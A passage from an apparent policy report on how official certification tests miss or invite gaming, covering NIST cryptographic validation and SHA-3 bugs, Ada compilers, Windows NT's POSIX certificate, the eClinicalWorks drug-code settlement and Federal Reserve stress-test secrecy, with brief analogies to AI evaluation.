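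The idea that vendors rehearsed the tests fits the record well. NIST published descriptions of its algorithm tests, so vendors could run similar tests themselves and get clear results. Module tests are harder to rehearse because they depend heavily on how the laboratory judges documents, design and physical protection. If rehearsal caused the improvement, algorithm failures should have fallen while module failures stayed about the same. Better programming should have reduced both, but module failures rose from 49% to 61%.

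That comparison is far from decisive. Most of the modules in Lee's count were probably tested against FIPS 140-1, while those in the 2011 figure were tested against its successor, and a tougher standard could have hidden a real improvement. If the 61% covers one quarter, it is based on only about 50 modules, and chance could shift it by about 13 percentage points in either direction. The laboratories may also have changed what they recorded as a security flaw.

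Rehearsal probably explains a large part of the fall, with reused code and the change in mix also contributing. Rehearsing for an algorithm test usually improves the product as well as the test result, because a vendor that gets a wrong hash has to find and correct the mistake in its code.

A vendor could pass a published test by storing the right answers. The National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, guarded against this in the tests it published in 1977 for hardware that ran DES. One set of inputs exercised the cipher's substitution tables in full. Another consisted of pseudorandom data, to show that the device was not "designed just to pass the test". A device that could only look up answers to the first set would fail on the second. Today's Monte Carlo tests use the same approach. It is a good defence against devices deliberately built to pass the test, but it doesn't catch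 honest mistakes on kinds of input that the test never uses.

### Programs that produced their own answer key

Finding such mistakes requires different tests. Mouha, Raunak and colleagues (2018) ran them on the entries to a competition that NIST had opened in 2007. Researchers had found a way to attack SHA-1, a widely used hash function, and NIST wanted a new standard, SHA-3. Each entrant had to design a hash function and write a reference implementation, a program that others could use as a model for their own. Entrants also had to supply known answer and Monte Carlo results, which they generated with code from NIST.

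A tester can get the right answers for an established algorithm from someone else's program, but these designs were new, so the answers came from the entrants' own programs. Testers could use them to check whether a second program, such as a faster version or a copy on another kind of computer, agreed with the first on the listed messages, but not whether the first program followed its written design. If the first program ignored the last byte of a message, the answer key would contain the hash of the shortened message, so every program with the same mistake would pass and a correct program would fail. Testers also couldn't use the answers to check how a program handled messages that were not on the list.

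Mouha and colleagues tested hash functions without needing known correct outputs, by checking properties that every hash function should have. One test changes bits in the message and checks that the hash changes too. Another changes bits just beyond the end of the message and checks that the hash stays the same. The Update Test supplies the message in pieces, as often happens with large files, and checks that the program gives the same hash however the message is divided. Combinatorial methods, which pick a small set of cases that still covers the important combinations, cut the number of cases by several orders of magnitude without missing more faults.

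These tests found bugs in 41 of the 86 reference implementations. One was in every submitted implementation of BLAKE, which reached the final. One version of BLAKE processes messages in blocks of 64 bytes. If a program passed in a piece shorter than that and then a piece of exactly 64 bytes, the code left the first piece out of the hash. An attacker could therefore alter that piece without changing the message's hash, which a hash function is supposed to prevent. The bug dated from 2008 and went undiscovered for seven years. A test that always passes in the whole message at once could not have found it.

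Years of expert attention to the designs did not reliably remove bugs from the code. Mouha (2024), in *How the SHA-3 Buffer Overflow Was Found using KLEE*, gives failure rates of 47% in the first round, 36% in the second and 40% in the final, where the figure represents only two of five programs. The judges were also choosing a strong design, which can have a badly written reference program.

The 41 failures show that matching an answer key proves little when the program under test produced the key. They don't measure how often the official validation programmes miss bugs, because the entries were not validated products. The kind of test that found the failures is also useful for AI, where the right answer is often unknown. For example, a firm may not know what credit score an applicant deserves, but it can check that the score stays the same when only the applicant's name changes.

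### Messages of four gigabytes

Official validation missed a serious bug in CoreCrypto, Apple's cryptographic library. Mouha and Celi (2020) found the bug and reported it in *Extending NIST's CAVP Testing of Cryptographic Hash Function Implementations*. On inputs of about four gibibytes (2³² bytes) or more, 11 of the library's 12 hash functions went into an infinite loop instead of producing a hash. Other functions that depended on them, including a digital signature method, failed too. The bug was in every version of CoreCrypto that had a current FIPS 140-2 validation.

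The official hash tests used messages of at most 65,535 bits, or about eight kilobytes. The shortest input that triggered the bug was around half a million times longer. Choosing a different laboratory would not have helped Apple, because all the laboratories had to use NIST's tests. Testing with more pseudorandom data would not have helped either if all the messages were short. This is the same kind of joint miss as in the ten-firm example.

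Whether the official tests made things worse depends on whether they replaced Apple's own tests or added to them. If Apple would have tried very long inputs but stopped testing once it had a certificate, the programme narrowed Apple's testing. If Apple would never have tried them, the programme did no harm in this case and still checked everything else. The bug is consistent with either case, but it shows that a certificate can give buyers confidence about inputs that nobody has tested.

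NIST responded by adding the Large Data Test, which makes an implementation hash a message of several gigabytes. The two researchers who found the fault in Apple's code wrote the test, and it later caught a bug in the SHA-3 code of GnuPG, a free encryption program, and another in NSS, Mozilla's cryptographic library. The best argument for a shared official suite is that a test prompted by one company's bug can expose bugs in other groups' software. If Apple had found its bug privately and fixed only its own code, the others might have kept theirs for years.

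The new test still left a gap, which became apparent in 2022. *A Vulnerability in Implementations of SHA-3, SHAKE, EdDSA, and Other NIST-Approved Algorithms* (Mouha and Celi, 2023) describes a bug in code from the designers of Keccak, the entry that won the competition and became SHA-3. The bug had been in the code since January 2011. The programming languages Python and PHP included copies of the code, so they had the bug too.

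The Keccak code keeps a small store of bytes that do not yet fill a block. When more bytes arrive, it adds their count to the count already waiting and checks whether the total exceeds the size of a block. The faulty version used 32-bit numbers for this sum, which go up to 4,294,967,295 and then restart from zero. If one byte was waiting and 4,294,967,295 more arrived, the total came out as zero, so the check passed and the program wrote data far beyond the end of the store. Mouha and Celi built a file that used the bug to run an attacker's code on the computer that hashed it. The US vulnerability database rated the bug 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

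A single long message doesn't trigger this fault, because no bytes are waiting when it arrives, so the Large Data Test would have missed it. Mouha and Celi wrote another test, which supplies one byte and then 4,294,967,295 more. The test file is tiny because it contains one byte and an instruction to repeat it.

Each new test came after somebody had found the bug by other means, so a suite that grows this way will always lag behind the bugs. Mouha (2023) tried a more general method on the five SHA-3 finalists, using KLEE, a program that treats the lengths of the pieces as unknowns and works through the possible cases instead of trying one length at a time. KLEE found each of the known bugs in BLAKE, Keccak and CoreCrypto within about five seconds. It also found a bug in Grøstl, another finalist, that had gone unreported since 2008.

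KLEE took between 10 seconds and 12 minutes to prove that the corrected code kept count properly at every length. The method checked only the counters, so the hash could still be wrong for another reason. The proof for Keccak also used a block size of 128 bytes, which none of the SHA-3 functions has, and Mouha already knew roughly where to look for errors.

### Up to two years for a certificate

Firms also have to wait for official validation. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026), in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, report that testing and validating a module has recently taken as long as two years. Vendors now update cryptographic software every few weeks or months. Celi and colleagues blame the delays on a shortage of staff, incomplete submissions and unclear documentation, and acknowledge that buyers have fewer products to choose from as a result.

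The queue was still long in late 2026. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) had 181 modules on 30 November. Of the 172 listed publicly, about 100 were with the governments' reviewers or waiting for them. Another 65 were with laboratories that had to answer comments or resubmit their reports. One storage drive from SK hynix had been waiting for a review since August 2025. These waits are in addition to the time spent on testing, since a module joins the list only after the laboratory has finished its tests, according to NIST's *Modules In Process*.

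A change of standard made the wait a bigger problem. NIST was due to move all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to a "historical" list on 21 September 2026, whether or not the replacement products were ready. FedRAMP (2026), the US government's approval programme for cloud services, counted 285 modules under review in July and another 234 in laboratories. It told cloud companies that they could switch to a module that already had the new certificate. If they instead kept the old module or moved early to one still in the queue, they had to record an open vulnerability. FedRAMP would not advise them which to choose.

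If the July and November counts cover the same stages, the queue shrank by more than a third in four months. NIST was introducing new software during 2026, but the counts don't show whether the software caused the drop.

The software deals with paperwork more than testing. One part works out which requirements apply to a given kind of module, so reviewers don't have to decide each time. Another immediately reports gaps and inconsistencies in a laboratory's submission. Previously, the laboratory might have waited months for a reviewer's comment. NIST had already automated the algorithm tests. Celi and colleagues still want a person to check that each submission makes sense, for example that nobody has entered a network switch as a software module. These changes should save time, but they would not catch a test that stops at 65,535 bits if the report on it was complete and consistent.

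The project may also change who does the testing. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2025) describes letting accredited organizations test their own products and report directly to NIST. That would remove a step, and a vendor's engineers know their code better than an outside laboratory does. But it would also end the outside testing that has found flaws in about half of the modules.

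Automation may reach security fixes later than new products, because the 2026 draft covers first submissions of whole modules and leaves fixes to a later phase. When a vendor corrects a bug like the one in CoreCrypto, the old certificate doesn't cover the changed code. Until the new version passes, a buyer may have to choose between a validated module with a known bug and a corrected one without a certificate. A pass mark for AI products could create the same problem if developers changed their models faster than a government could test them.

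## Compilers, operating systems and health records that passed official tests

Apple's CoreCrypto bug got past the official tests by accident, but products also pass official tests and disappoint their buyers for foreseeable reasons. A vendor may honestly meet a standard that omits much of what buyers need, do exactly what the standard requires but leave out whatever would make the product useful, or fake the test result. The US government has encountered all three, or believed it had, in Ada compilers, Microsoft's Windows NT and eClinicalWorks's health records software.

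### Two validated Ada compilers

A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions that a computer can run. The US Defense Department required many of its projects to use the programming language Ada, and Ada compilers had to pass an official test suite, the ACVC, before vendors could sell them to the department. The suite tested only conformance to the Ada standard, which doesn't cover how fast a compiler works or how good its manuals are.

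A project team needs a compiler that does more than pass validation. In 1987 the Aerospace Corporation, which worked for the Air Force, published a definition of a "production quality" Ada compiler with 144 requirements, almost all of which went beyond validation. In *An Analysis of "The Definition of a Production Quality Ada Compiler"*, Petrick and Yanke (1989) wrote a test for each requirement and ran the tests on two validated compilers, one from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) and one from Telesoft.

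Most of the tests ran Ada code. One checked that a program library could hold 2,048 units, and another that a subprogram could take 64 inputs. Petrick and Yanke kept the code very simple so that a compiler would not fail for an unrelated reason. About 30% of the tests were manual, such as checking whether a user's guide existed.

Fourteen of the requirements were essential. DEC's compiler failed one, on compilation speed. Telesoft's failed six: two on compilation speed, and one each on the size of the programs it produced, the speed of those programs, its error rate and its field testing. Seven of the other eight were about manuals and documents, and the last was that the compiler had passed validation, which both had.

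Petrick and Yanke also gave each of the 144 requirements a weight from 1 to 10. DEC's compiler then scored 88% and Telesoft's 67%. If only the essential requirements were counted, all equally, the scores would be 93% and 57%. Petrick and Yanke warned that the scores depended on the weights and on whether the requirements were sound, and that two compilers were too few to show what a good score would be. They also expected both products to improve.

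The study is good evidence that validated compilers could differ a lot in ways that mattered to buyers. Nobody knows how Telesoft's compiler would have performed if the company hadn't needed to pass the validation tests, so the study is not evidence that validation did any harm.

### The argument over what passing should prove

In April 1996 Robert Dewar and Ken Garlington argued on an online forum about whether the government should test compilers for more than conformance. Dewar's company, Ada Core Technologies, developed the GNAT compiler, and he sat on the committee that reviewed the official test suite. Garlington was a compiler customer who worked on software for the F-22 fighter. He wanted to know whether changing or adding to the suite could improve every vendor's compilers.

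Dewar (1996), in *Ada Core Technologies and Ada95 Standards*, replied that conformance was only one part of quality. GNAT's customers had eight kinds of problem, and the suite dealt with two: compilers that crashed or gave a wrong message, and compilers that produced wrong code. The rest included slow performance, confusing error messages, capacity limits, and differences between compilers on points the standard leaves open. Those differences were by far the biggest problem for the many customers who were moving large applications to GNAT from other compilers. They could learn very little from a certificate about how hard the move would be.

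Dewar also thought that official testing could lower quality. Vendors had to pass the suite before they did anything else, and this took considerable effort that they could not then spend on stress tests, performance tests or checks on how they developed their software. A suite with ten times as many tests would improve conformance, but Dewar, who had to manage this trade-off, expected the loss of other work to outweigh the gain. This is the competition for effort in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

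Dewar gave no figures on hours spent or faults missed, and a vendor has an obvious reason to resist more compulsory tests. The diversion may also have been fairly small in 1996. An official, witnessed run of the suite cost around $20,000, and Dewar thought validation added little to the price of a compiler. His company also used the suite for its own quality control, rerunning it whenever it changed GNAT. His warning applies mainly to a much larger suite.

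Garlington (1996), in *The Ada Compiler Evaluation System*, pointed out that the suite was the only measure of quality that every vendor had to meet. Vendors did not have to use the many other tools and standards that existed, so each customer had to request and pay for any extra checks. If the tester then gave the results to later customers for free, the first customer had paid for everyone, which had happened to Garlington more than once. Otherwise, customers paid again for the same work. Garlington also asked why, if customers should pay for the quality they wanted, the same rule did not apply to validation.

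This is a strong argument if the aim is to raise baseline quality, because voluntary tools mostly reach vendors that already care about testing. One example available to the forum was ACES, a voluntary evaluation suite. Philip Brashear, who had led work on both ACES and the official suite, knew that some vendors used ACES and thought all of them might. The makers of the AI toolkits have similar trouble counting their users.

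Three days later, Dewar (1996), in *The Ada Compiler Evaluation System*, answered that the Defense Department should require only what was worth the cost to all its Ada projects. Conformance arguably qualified, because it settled what counted as an Ada compiler. Any further requirement that didn't help a particular project would make its compiler worse, by taking effort away from work that did. Customers who wanted more could demand it from vendors, as some had when they made Alsys get a certificate for its quality management. Major projects would have to evaluate compilers for themselves even if there were a central test.

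Neither Garlington nor Dewar believed that passing the official tests proved a compiler's quality. They disagreed about whether any further check would be useful to nearly everyone, and had little data to settle the question. Garlington cited a 1983 estimate that path testing, which tries the different routes through a program's code, catches about 35% of bugs. Dewar knew of no evidence that this held for compilers, and thought that full path testing of a compiler might be impossible.

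The answer probably depends on how much influence a customer has. A contractor building a fighter aircraft can refuse to buy from a vendor that won't supply ACES results. A small firm usually can't, so it gets the checks the government requires and any that larger customers have asked for.

### Windows NT at the Coast Guard

Anyone who used an Ada compiler relied on the part that the government had tested, but a customer could run Windows NT for years without using the part that had passed an official test.

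POSIX is a family of standards meant to make programs easier to move between operating systems. Programs rely on the operating system for tasks such as opening files, and the many versions of UNIX had come to handle these requests differently. The first standard, POSIX.1, defined a common set of requests so that programmers could move their source code to any system that supported them. NIST adopted POSIX.1 as a federal standard and wrote a test suite for it. Microsoft then built a POSIX subsystem into Windows NT because of the federal requirement, according to its *POSIX and UNIX Support in Windows*.

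Tech Monitor explained about a year after the standard came out that a computer had to be able to offer POSIX, but didn't have to use POSIX for the work the government bought it to do.

This became important when the Coast Guard set out to buy up to 25,000 networked computers. Its existing system ran only on one supplier's hardware, and it wanted to move towards open standards, so it asked for a POSIX-compliant operating system with certificates from NIST. Unisys won the competition by offering Windows NT. Washington Technology's *Unisys Wins Coast Guard Workstation Contract* (1995) put the contract at $188 million over five years.

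Two rival bidders, C3 and Tisoft, challenged the choice before the General Services Administration Board of Contract Appeals (GSBCA), which heard disputes over such contracts. Windows NT runs programs written for Windows through a subsystem called Win32, and programs written for POSIX through a separate POSIX subsystem. The Coast Guard had specified that its database and e-mail must "run under the POSIX operating system", but the products that Unisys offered used Win32. The database and e-mail programs, which the Coast Guard considered essential to its work, would therefore not use the certified POSIX interface.

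The board ruled for Unisys in June 1995. In GSBCA's *C3, Inc., and Tisoft, Inc. v. General Services Administration* (1995), it first decided that Windows NT was a single operating system. A computer science professor had testified that the POSIX subsystem and the core of NT together were themselves an operating system, but the board found this view too erudite. It then reasoned that NT as a whole was POSIX-compliant because the certified interface was an integral part of it, and that any program running on NT therefore ran under a POSIX operating system, whichever subsystem it used.

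NIST staff had told the board that a certificate covered only one interface to an operating system and that they had no suite for testing the rest. The head of the POSIX testing programme wouldn't define "operating system". The board acknowledged that in an earlier case it had wrongly taken a NIST certificate to cover a whole operating system. If judges who specialized in these contracts could make that mistake, a busy procurement officer could easily make it too.

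Two NIST officials raised further caveats in Route Fifty's *NT is Posix-compliant, GSBCA decides; ruling raises questions*. Martha Gray, who administered the tests, said NT lacked some optional POSIX features, such as modem controls and mountable file systems. She worried that many procurement managers who asked for POSIX didn't understand what it did and didn't include. The losing bidders had also complained that NT did not pass the main tests cleanly. Roger Martin explained that the test suite sometimes can't clear a product on every point or clearly identify the problem, perhaps because the standard measures the wrong thing for that product. NIST could then let the product through with a special code, which Martin preferred to describe as "This test did not fail" rather than as a true pass.

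The Coast Guard's own choices helped NT, though. It had considered requiring a system built directly on POSIX, but decided against it because only UNIX would have qualified and it wanted more competition. It also gave bidders no extra credit for making programs easier to move. Unisys first planned to offer UNIX on the servers, then switched to NT, partly because NT did well on ease of use, which the Coast Guard did score. The board also thought that NT would leave the Coast Guard with more portable programs than it had before. The certificate allowed NT to compete, but NT may have suited the Coast Guard well for reasons unrelated to POSIX.

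### Why Korn's team could not use the subsystem

The subsystem was much less satisfactory for programmers who wanted to use POSIX. David Korn's team at AT&T expected its software tools to work in NT's subsystem because most of them needed only the POSIX interface, but *Porting UNIX to Windows NT* (Korn 1997) reports that the team was wrong.

Microsoft had closed the subsystem off from the rest of Windows. A program inside it could use only the functions in the 1990 standard. It couldn't even start Microsoft's C compiler, which programmers need to build other programs. Korn's team managed to move a few stand-alone tools, including pax, which packs files into archives. For everything else, the team wrote its own library on top of Win32. One person got the basics working in three months, and AT&T then hired two or three more developers to help.

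Korn's account helps separate the effects of Microsoft's choices from the limits of the standard. The team originally meant its library to provide only POSIX.1, the standard Microsoft had implemented, and Korn judged that this would be enough for about 80 of the team's utilities. Microsoft's subsystem would presumably have run many of them if it had been open to the rest of Windows. But Korn also found that most real programs need things that POSIX.1 leaves out, such as network connections. Those programs would have failed on any system that provided only POSIX.1.

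Korn accused Microsoft of making its POSIX subsystem "as useless as possible". A programmer quoted in Webster (2009), in *Working to rule*, thought its only purpose was to let government buyers tick a box. Both critics had a stake in UNIX, and neither had direct evidence of Microsoft's motives. The lack of a POSIX subsystem in Windows 95 also gave Korn's team another reason to write its own library. Still, Microsoft itself says it included the subsystem because of the federal requirement, and the design is consistent with wanting to do no more than meet that requirement.

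Allison observed in *A Tale of Two Standards* that NT had official POSIX branding while generic Linux, a free system modelled on UNIX, had none. Vendors hired the testing laboratories, and Linux had no single vendor to do so. A buyer who insisted on a certificate could therefore have rejected Linux, which ran UNIX programs well, and accepted NT, which barely ran them.

Microsoft's subsystem did gain useful features after the government tightened its requirements, though another company added them and customers had to get a separate product. From April 1996, federal agencies could no longer buy operating systems that lacked POSIX.2, which covers commands and utilities, and NT had only POSIX.1. Route Fifty's *Unix, Windows NT inch toward common platform ground* (1996) reported that a small company, Softway Systems, had licensed NT's source code and built an add-on that met both standards. According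 to Korn, Softway also said it would open the subsystem to Win32 programs.

### Sixteen drug codes

The case against eClinicalWorks was about concealment, whereas Unisys told the Coast Guard what it was selling, and NIST's public register showed how NT provided POSIX.

Under a 2009 law, the US government paid doctors and hospitals to use certified electronic health records. To get a certificate, a vendor had to declare that its product met the federal criteria and pass tests run by an approved body. Customers using an uncertified product could not collect the payments, so a lot of money depended on passing.

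Vendors could read the test procedures in advance. *170.304.b eRx v1.1*, an early procedure for electronic prescribing, showed that the tester would check new prescriptions but not the other kinds of message in the same standard.

One criterion concerned standard drug codes, which help one computer system recognize a drug recorded by another. The software had to be able to retrieve the code for any drug from a complete database. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, eClinicalWorks instead typed the 16 codes it needed for the tests directly into its program. On this account, the software would handle every drug in the test correctly but lack the standard codes for other drugs.

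The government also alleged that the software did not accurately log what users did, and that in some situations it failed to record orders for scans reliably or to check for interactions between drugs. It further alleged that the software did not meet a requirement to let customers move patient data to another vendor's product, and that eClinicalWorks paid kickbacks to customers who promoted its software.

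In May 2017 eClinicalWorks, three of its founders and three other employees agreed to pay a total of $155 million to settle the government's claims. The settlement included no finding of liability, so the claims remained allegations. The company also accepted five years of oversight, including regular reports by an independent organization on its quality control. It had to give customers updated software for free and transfer their data to a competitor if they asked.

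Testing with randomly chosen drugs would have exposed this kind of trick. If the full database held 5,000 drugs, a program with 16 codes would have about one chance in 300 of having the code for the drug chosen. The National Bureau of Standards had included pseudorandom data in its 1977 tests of encryption devices for the same reason.

The lawsuit was brought on the government's behalf by a whistleblower rather than by the certifying body. Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City, received about $30 million for bringing it. Few people are in a position to notice such a fault, and even fewer are willing to sue over it.

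In Docnotes' *Parsing eCW's $155M payment to the government* (2017), a former federal official who had worked on certification claimed that eClinicalWorks was not the only vendor to cheat, but did not name the others or say how many there were. The official added that the software a vendor submits for testing often differs from what its customers receive. For example, a product might exchange data with other systems during the test, but customers might have to pay extra to switch that feature on. This could be minimal compliance or deceit, depending largely on what the vendor told its customers.

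The official thought the case showed why certification mattered, but one reader who replied on The Health Care Blog thought it showed certification was a sham. The reader complained that vendors spent nearly all their resources keeping up with the requirements, leaving almost nothing for safety or ease of use. This complaint is much stronger than Dewar's but has no more data to support it.

### Health-record certification after the settlement

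The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, stopped testing at least one feature less than four months after the settlement. The version history of ONC's *§170.315(a)(10) Drug-formulary and preferred drug list checks* (2016) shows that from 21 September 2017, developers only had to declare that their software could check whether a list of covered or preferred drugs existed for a patient. A developer willing to fool a tester would find it easier to make a false declaration, although this feature is fairly minor and lying about it might still lead to a lawsuit like Delaney's.

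ONC still requires and publishes tests of electronic prescribing. ONC's *170.315(b)(3) Electronic prescribing* (2025) sets out what the developer must do and what the laboratory must verify, and it names the acceptable releases of the drug-code list. Publishing these details helps honest developers prepare, as NIST's published tests helped cryptography vendors, but it also lets dishonest developers know what they will be tested on.

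Developers later also had to test their certified products in real-world use, which should help if the product tested in the laboratory differs from the one used in the clinic. But developers design these tests themselves. In one test script from the health records software vendor TenEleven (2021), the tester logs in as "realworldtest", opens the record of one named patient, and confirms that the selected diagnoses and medications have carried over. For data export, the company planned to count the exports made in two weeks. That count shows whether people use the feature, but it is little evidence that the exported records are complete. Other vendors may well design better tests, but the rules allowed a real-world test to be much like a rehearsed one.

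In December 2025, ONC proposed to reduce these duties by no longer requiring plans for real-world tests. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* explains that developers would report full results only for certain interfaces that let other programs access the data. ONC had already told developers that it did not expect them to submit the plans, according to Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification*.

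The final rule came out in October 2026. It removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) puts the projected saving in compliance costs at $1.5 billion, but also reports that ONC had scaled its plans back considerably. The 2025 proposal is therefore a better guide to what officials wanted than to what developers must now do. Most of the rule takes effect on 27 December 2026.

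ONC's reasoning in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) is close to Dewar's. It expects developers to have more time for what doctors and hospitals need, and cheaper certification to bring in more competitors. Both could happen, but developers could also keep the savings and stop checking the features that ONC no longer requires. Garlington's concern also applies, since a small clinic has little power to demand a test that the government has dropped. Comparing faults in the 14 areas before and after the change would show which effect was larger.

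eClinicalWorks remains in the programme. eClinicalWorks' *Certified EHR Technology* lists its obligations as a certified vendor, including a promise not to stop customers from discussing problems with its software.

### How common each kind is

The clearest way to detect deceit is to try the product on inputs outside the official test. NT's subsystem would have passed, at least on the functions that POSIX.1 requires, and a program that included only 16 drug codes would have failed. But a failure doesn't prove deceit without evidence that the vendor knew about the flaw. Apple's CoreCrypto also failed on inputs outside its official tests, and nobody has accused Apple of cheating.

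Minimal compliance is harder to distinguish from honest compliance with a narrow test. Telesoft may have neglected speed because only conformance earned a certificate, or its engineers may have tried to make the compiler fast and failed. The 1989 results would look the same either way. The evidence is better for NT, because Microsoft had to decide to keep POSIX programs from using functions that Windows already had.

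The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Ada customers needed separate tests of speed and reliability, whoever paid for them. The Coast Guard could have explicitly required its database to use the POSIX interface, though it would probably have received fewer bids. Neither remedy would do much to stop a dishonest vendor, who could have typed in 160 drug codes if the official test had used that many.

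These cases show how official tests can fail, but not how often they do. Korn probably wouldn't have written a paper about the subsystem if the tools had moved without trouble, and a vendor whose drug codes worked wouldn't have been sued over them. Relying on such cases can make the problem look more common than it is. But vendors that cheat without being caught leave no court record, which makes the problem look rarer. The Ada study is less affected because Petrick and Yanke were mainly trying out a set of requirements, not investigating a suspect, but two compilers are too few to support an estimate for the whole market.

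ONC could get a much better estimate by testing a random sample of certified products, as customers receive them, on drugs picked from the full database. If one product in ten had only the codes from the official test, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9³⁰). Thirty clean results would be good evidence that this trick is uncommon, but they wouldn't be evidence about other ways to cheat.

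## Whether secret tests prevent copying: bank stress tests and AI test data

eClinicalWorks could allegedly get by with 16 drug codes because it knew which drugs the test would use. A secret test would have made that harder. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, kept many details of its bank stress test secret for more than a decade, partly to stop banks from copying its models, and then published the models in October 2025. US agencies now face the same choice with their tests for AI.

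### How the Fed tests a bank

The Federal Reserve's stress test estimates how much a large bank would lose in a hypothetical recession designed by the Fed. In the 2026 version, US unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). The test covers banks with at least $100 billion in assets, according to the Fed's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026), and 32 banks took it that year.

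The banks send the Fed data on their loans and other assets. The Fed's own models use the data to project each bank's revenue and losses over nine quarters, and then how much capital, the bank's cushion against losses, would remain. The results partly determine how much capital each large bank must hold. A bank whose capital falls from 12% to 9% of its risk-weighted assets in the hypothetical recession will generally need a bigger "stress capital buffer" than one whose capital falls from 12% to 10%. A better result therefore leaves a bank with more money to pay its shareholders, while none of the AI toolkits offers a similar reward.

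### What the Fed held back in 2019

In 2019 the Fed decided to reveal more about its models, but not everything, and explained why in a Federal Register notice.

One worry was that a bank could use the details to improve its result without reducing its risk. Suppose the Fed's model projects that two kinds of loan would each lose 5% in a recession, but one kind, which pays more interest, would really lose 8%. A bank that knows this can move $10 billion from the safer kind to the riskier kind. The test still projects a loss of $500 million on that money, but the real loss would be $800 million. If several big banks make the same move, they will all be in trouble at the same time.

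The Fed also worried that banks would stop developing their own ways of measuring risk and use models like the Fed's. It called this a "model monoculture", in which banks could miss risks peculiar to their own business. A bank that lends heavily against aircraft, for example, may learn little about the risks of those loans from a model designed for all large banks.

But the Fed also saw benefits in disclosure. Outside experts could check whether the models were sound and suggest better data, and banks could work out how buying or selling a set of loans would affect their capital. The Fed had already found that publishing each bank's estimated losses increased confidence, although many analysts and institutions had warned before the first test in 2009 that it would be destabilizing.

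The twelve comment letters on the Fed's plan disagreed about how much the Fed should disclose. Some argued that full disclosure would make the models more accurate. Others said banks should not be able to predict the test perfectly. One letter cited a study of an earlier stress test, run by the office that supervised the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and noted that full disclosure of the model had made that test ineffective.

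As a compromise, the Fed decided it would publish some important equations, the main variables, and projected loss rates for groups of similar loans. It would also publish hypothetical loan portfolios with the losses its models projected for them, so that outsiders could run their own models on the same loans and compare the results. *CCAR disclosure sheds new light on modelling default losses*, a Risk.net article, reported that banks complained they still couldn't plan their capital properly.

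### Results that banks could predict anyway

Hiding a model gives less protection if banks can guess their results without it. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, examined the results the Fed published for 2009, 2012, 2013 and 2014. Eighteen banks took part in all four rounds.

The projected dollar losses for each bank and type of loan followed nearly the same pattern from year to year, with a correlation of 0.96 between 2012 and 2013 and 0.99 between 2013 and 2014, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of this similarity reflects size, because a bank with far more mortgages than its rivals will lose more on them every year. Loss rates, which adjust for size by dividing the projected loss by the amount lent, were less predictable but became more predictable over time.

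| Type of loan | Correlation of loss rates, 2012 and 2013 | Correlation of loss rates, 2013 and 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Second mortgages | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Business loans | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Commercial property | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Credit cards | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Other consumer loans | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Other loans | 0.17 | 0.55 |

With at most 18 banks in each row, chance could easily explain a small rise like the one for business loans, but it is a less convincing explanation for increases in all seven rows.

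In 2014 the Fed also published results for two imaginary recessions, one worse than the other. Each consisted of 28 economic variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers, so the two could have differed in many ways. Glasserman and Tangirala plotted each bank's loss rates in one recession against its loss rates in the other and fitted a straight line. Across 30 banks, the line explained 96% of the variation on average. At Bank of America, losses on all seven types of loan were about a quarter worse in the harsher recession. The second recession therefore added very little information. An AI evaluation kit could have the same weakness if it contained many question sets that all measured much the same thing.

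Investors did not seem to learn much from the 2014 results either. Shares of banks with worse projected losses did not fall more than other banks' shares the next day. This evidence is weaker because it covers fewer than 20 banks on a single day.

Some predictability is expected, because a bank with similar loans facing a similar recession should get a similar result. Knowing last year's result doesn't tell a bank which new loans have risks that the Fed's model underestimates, so secrecy may still have limited gaming. Glasserman and Tangirala were concerned because real crises are not predictable, and because a routine test could lead banks to take new risks that are harder to detect. They suggested using different kinds of scenarios, using many more scenarios, or modelling how trouble at one bank spreads to others, but they didn't recommend more secrecy.

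### Did the banks copy the Fed?

A bank can predict its result without copying the Fed's model. Economists at the New York Fed could check for copying because large banks had to run the Fed's scenario through their own models and publish the results. If banks were copying, their projections should have moved towards the Fed's.

For the 18 largest banks taken together, the Fed's and the banks' loss projections got closer. *Becoming More Alike?* (Hirtle, Kovner and McKay, 2014) found that the Fed projected a total loss of $188 billion in 2014 and the banks about $130 billion, a smaller gap than in 2013. In 2015, the gap narrowed again, from about $58 billion to about $40 billion. *Are BHC and Federal Reserve Stress Test Results Converging?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2015) reports that the Fed projected about $200 billion that year and the banks about $160 billion.

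The loan loss projections look much less like copying. The gap between the Fed's and the banks' projections grew by $20 billion between 2013 and 2014. It narrowed in 2015, but mainly because the Fed's projection fell while the banks' stayed about the same, and copying would require the banks' projections to change. In 2015 the projections moved closer together for most kinds of consumer lending and further apart for business lending.

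Totals can hide what individual banks do, so Liberty Street Economics' *Are BHCs Mimicking the Fed's Stress Test Results?* (2015) looked at each bank separately. In simplified form, the economists estimated

ΔB = β(F − B) + γΔF

B is the bank's projection last year and F is the Fed's projection for the same bank. ΔB and ΔF are the changes in those projections this year. If the Fed projected a loan loss rate of 8% and the bank projected 6%, a bank that copied the Fed completely (β = 1) would raise its projection by two points the next year. A bank that ignored the Fed would have a β of zero. The last term allows for changes that affect both projections, such as a harsher scenario.

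The economists found no significant sign that banks moved their projections of loan losses and pre-tax income closer to the Fed's. When the Fed projected a higher loan loss rate than a bank did, the bank lowered its own projection the next year almost half the time. Banks did move closer to the Fed's projections of revenue before losses, but the gap between the two projections explained little of the change.

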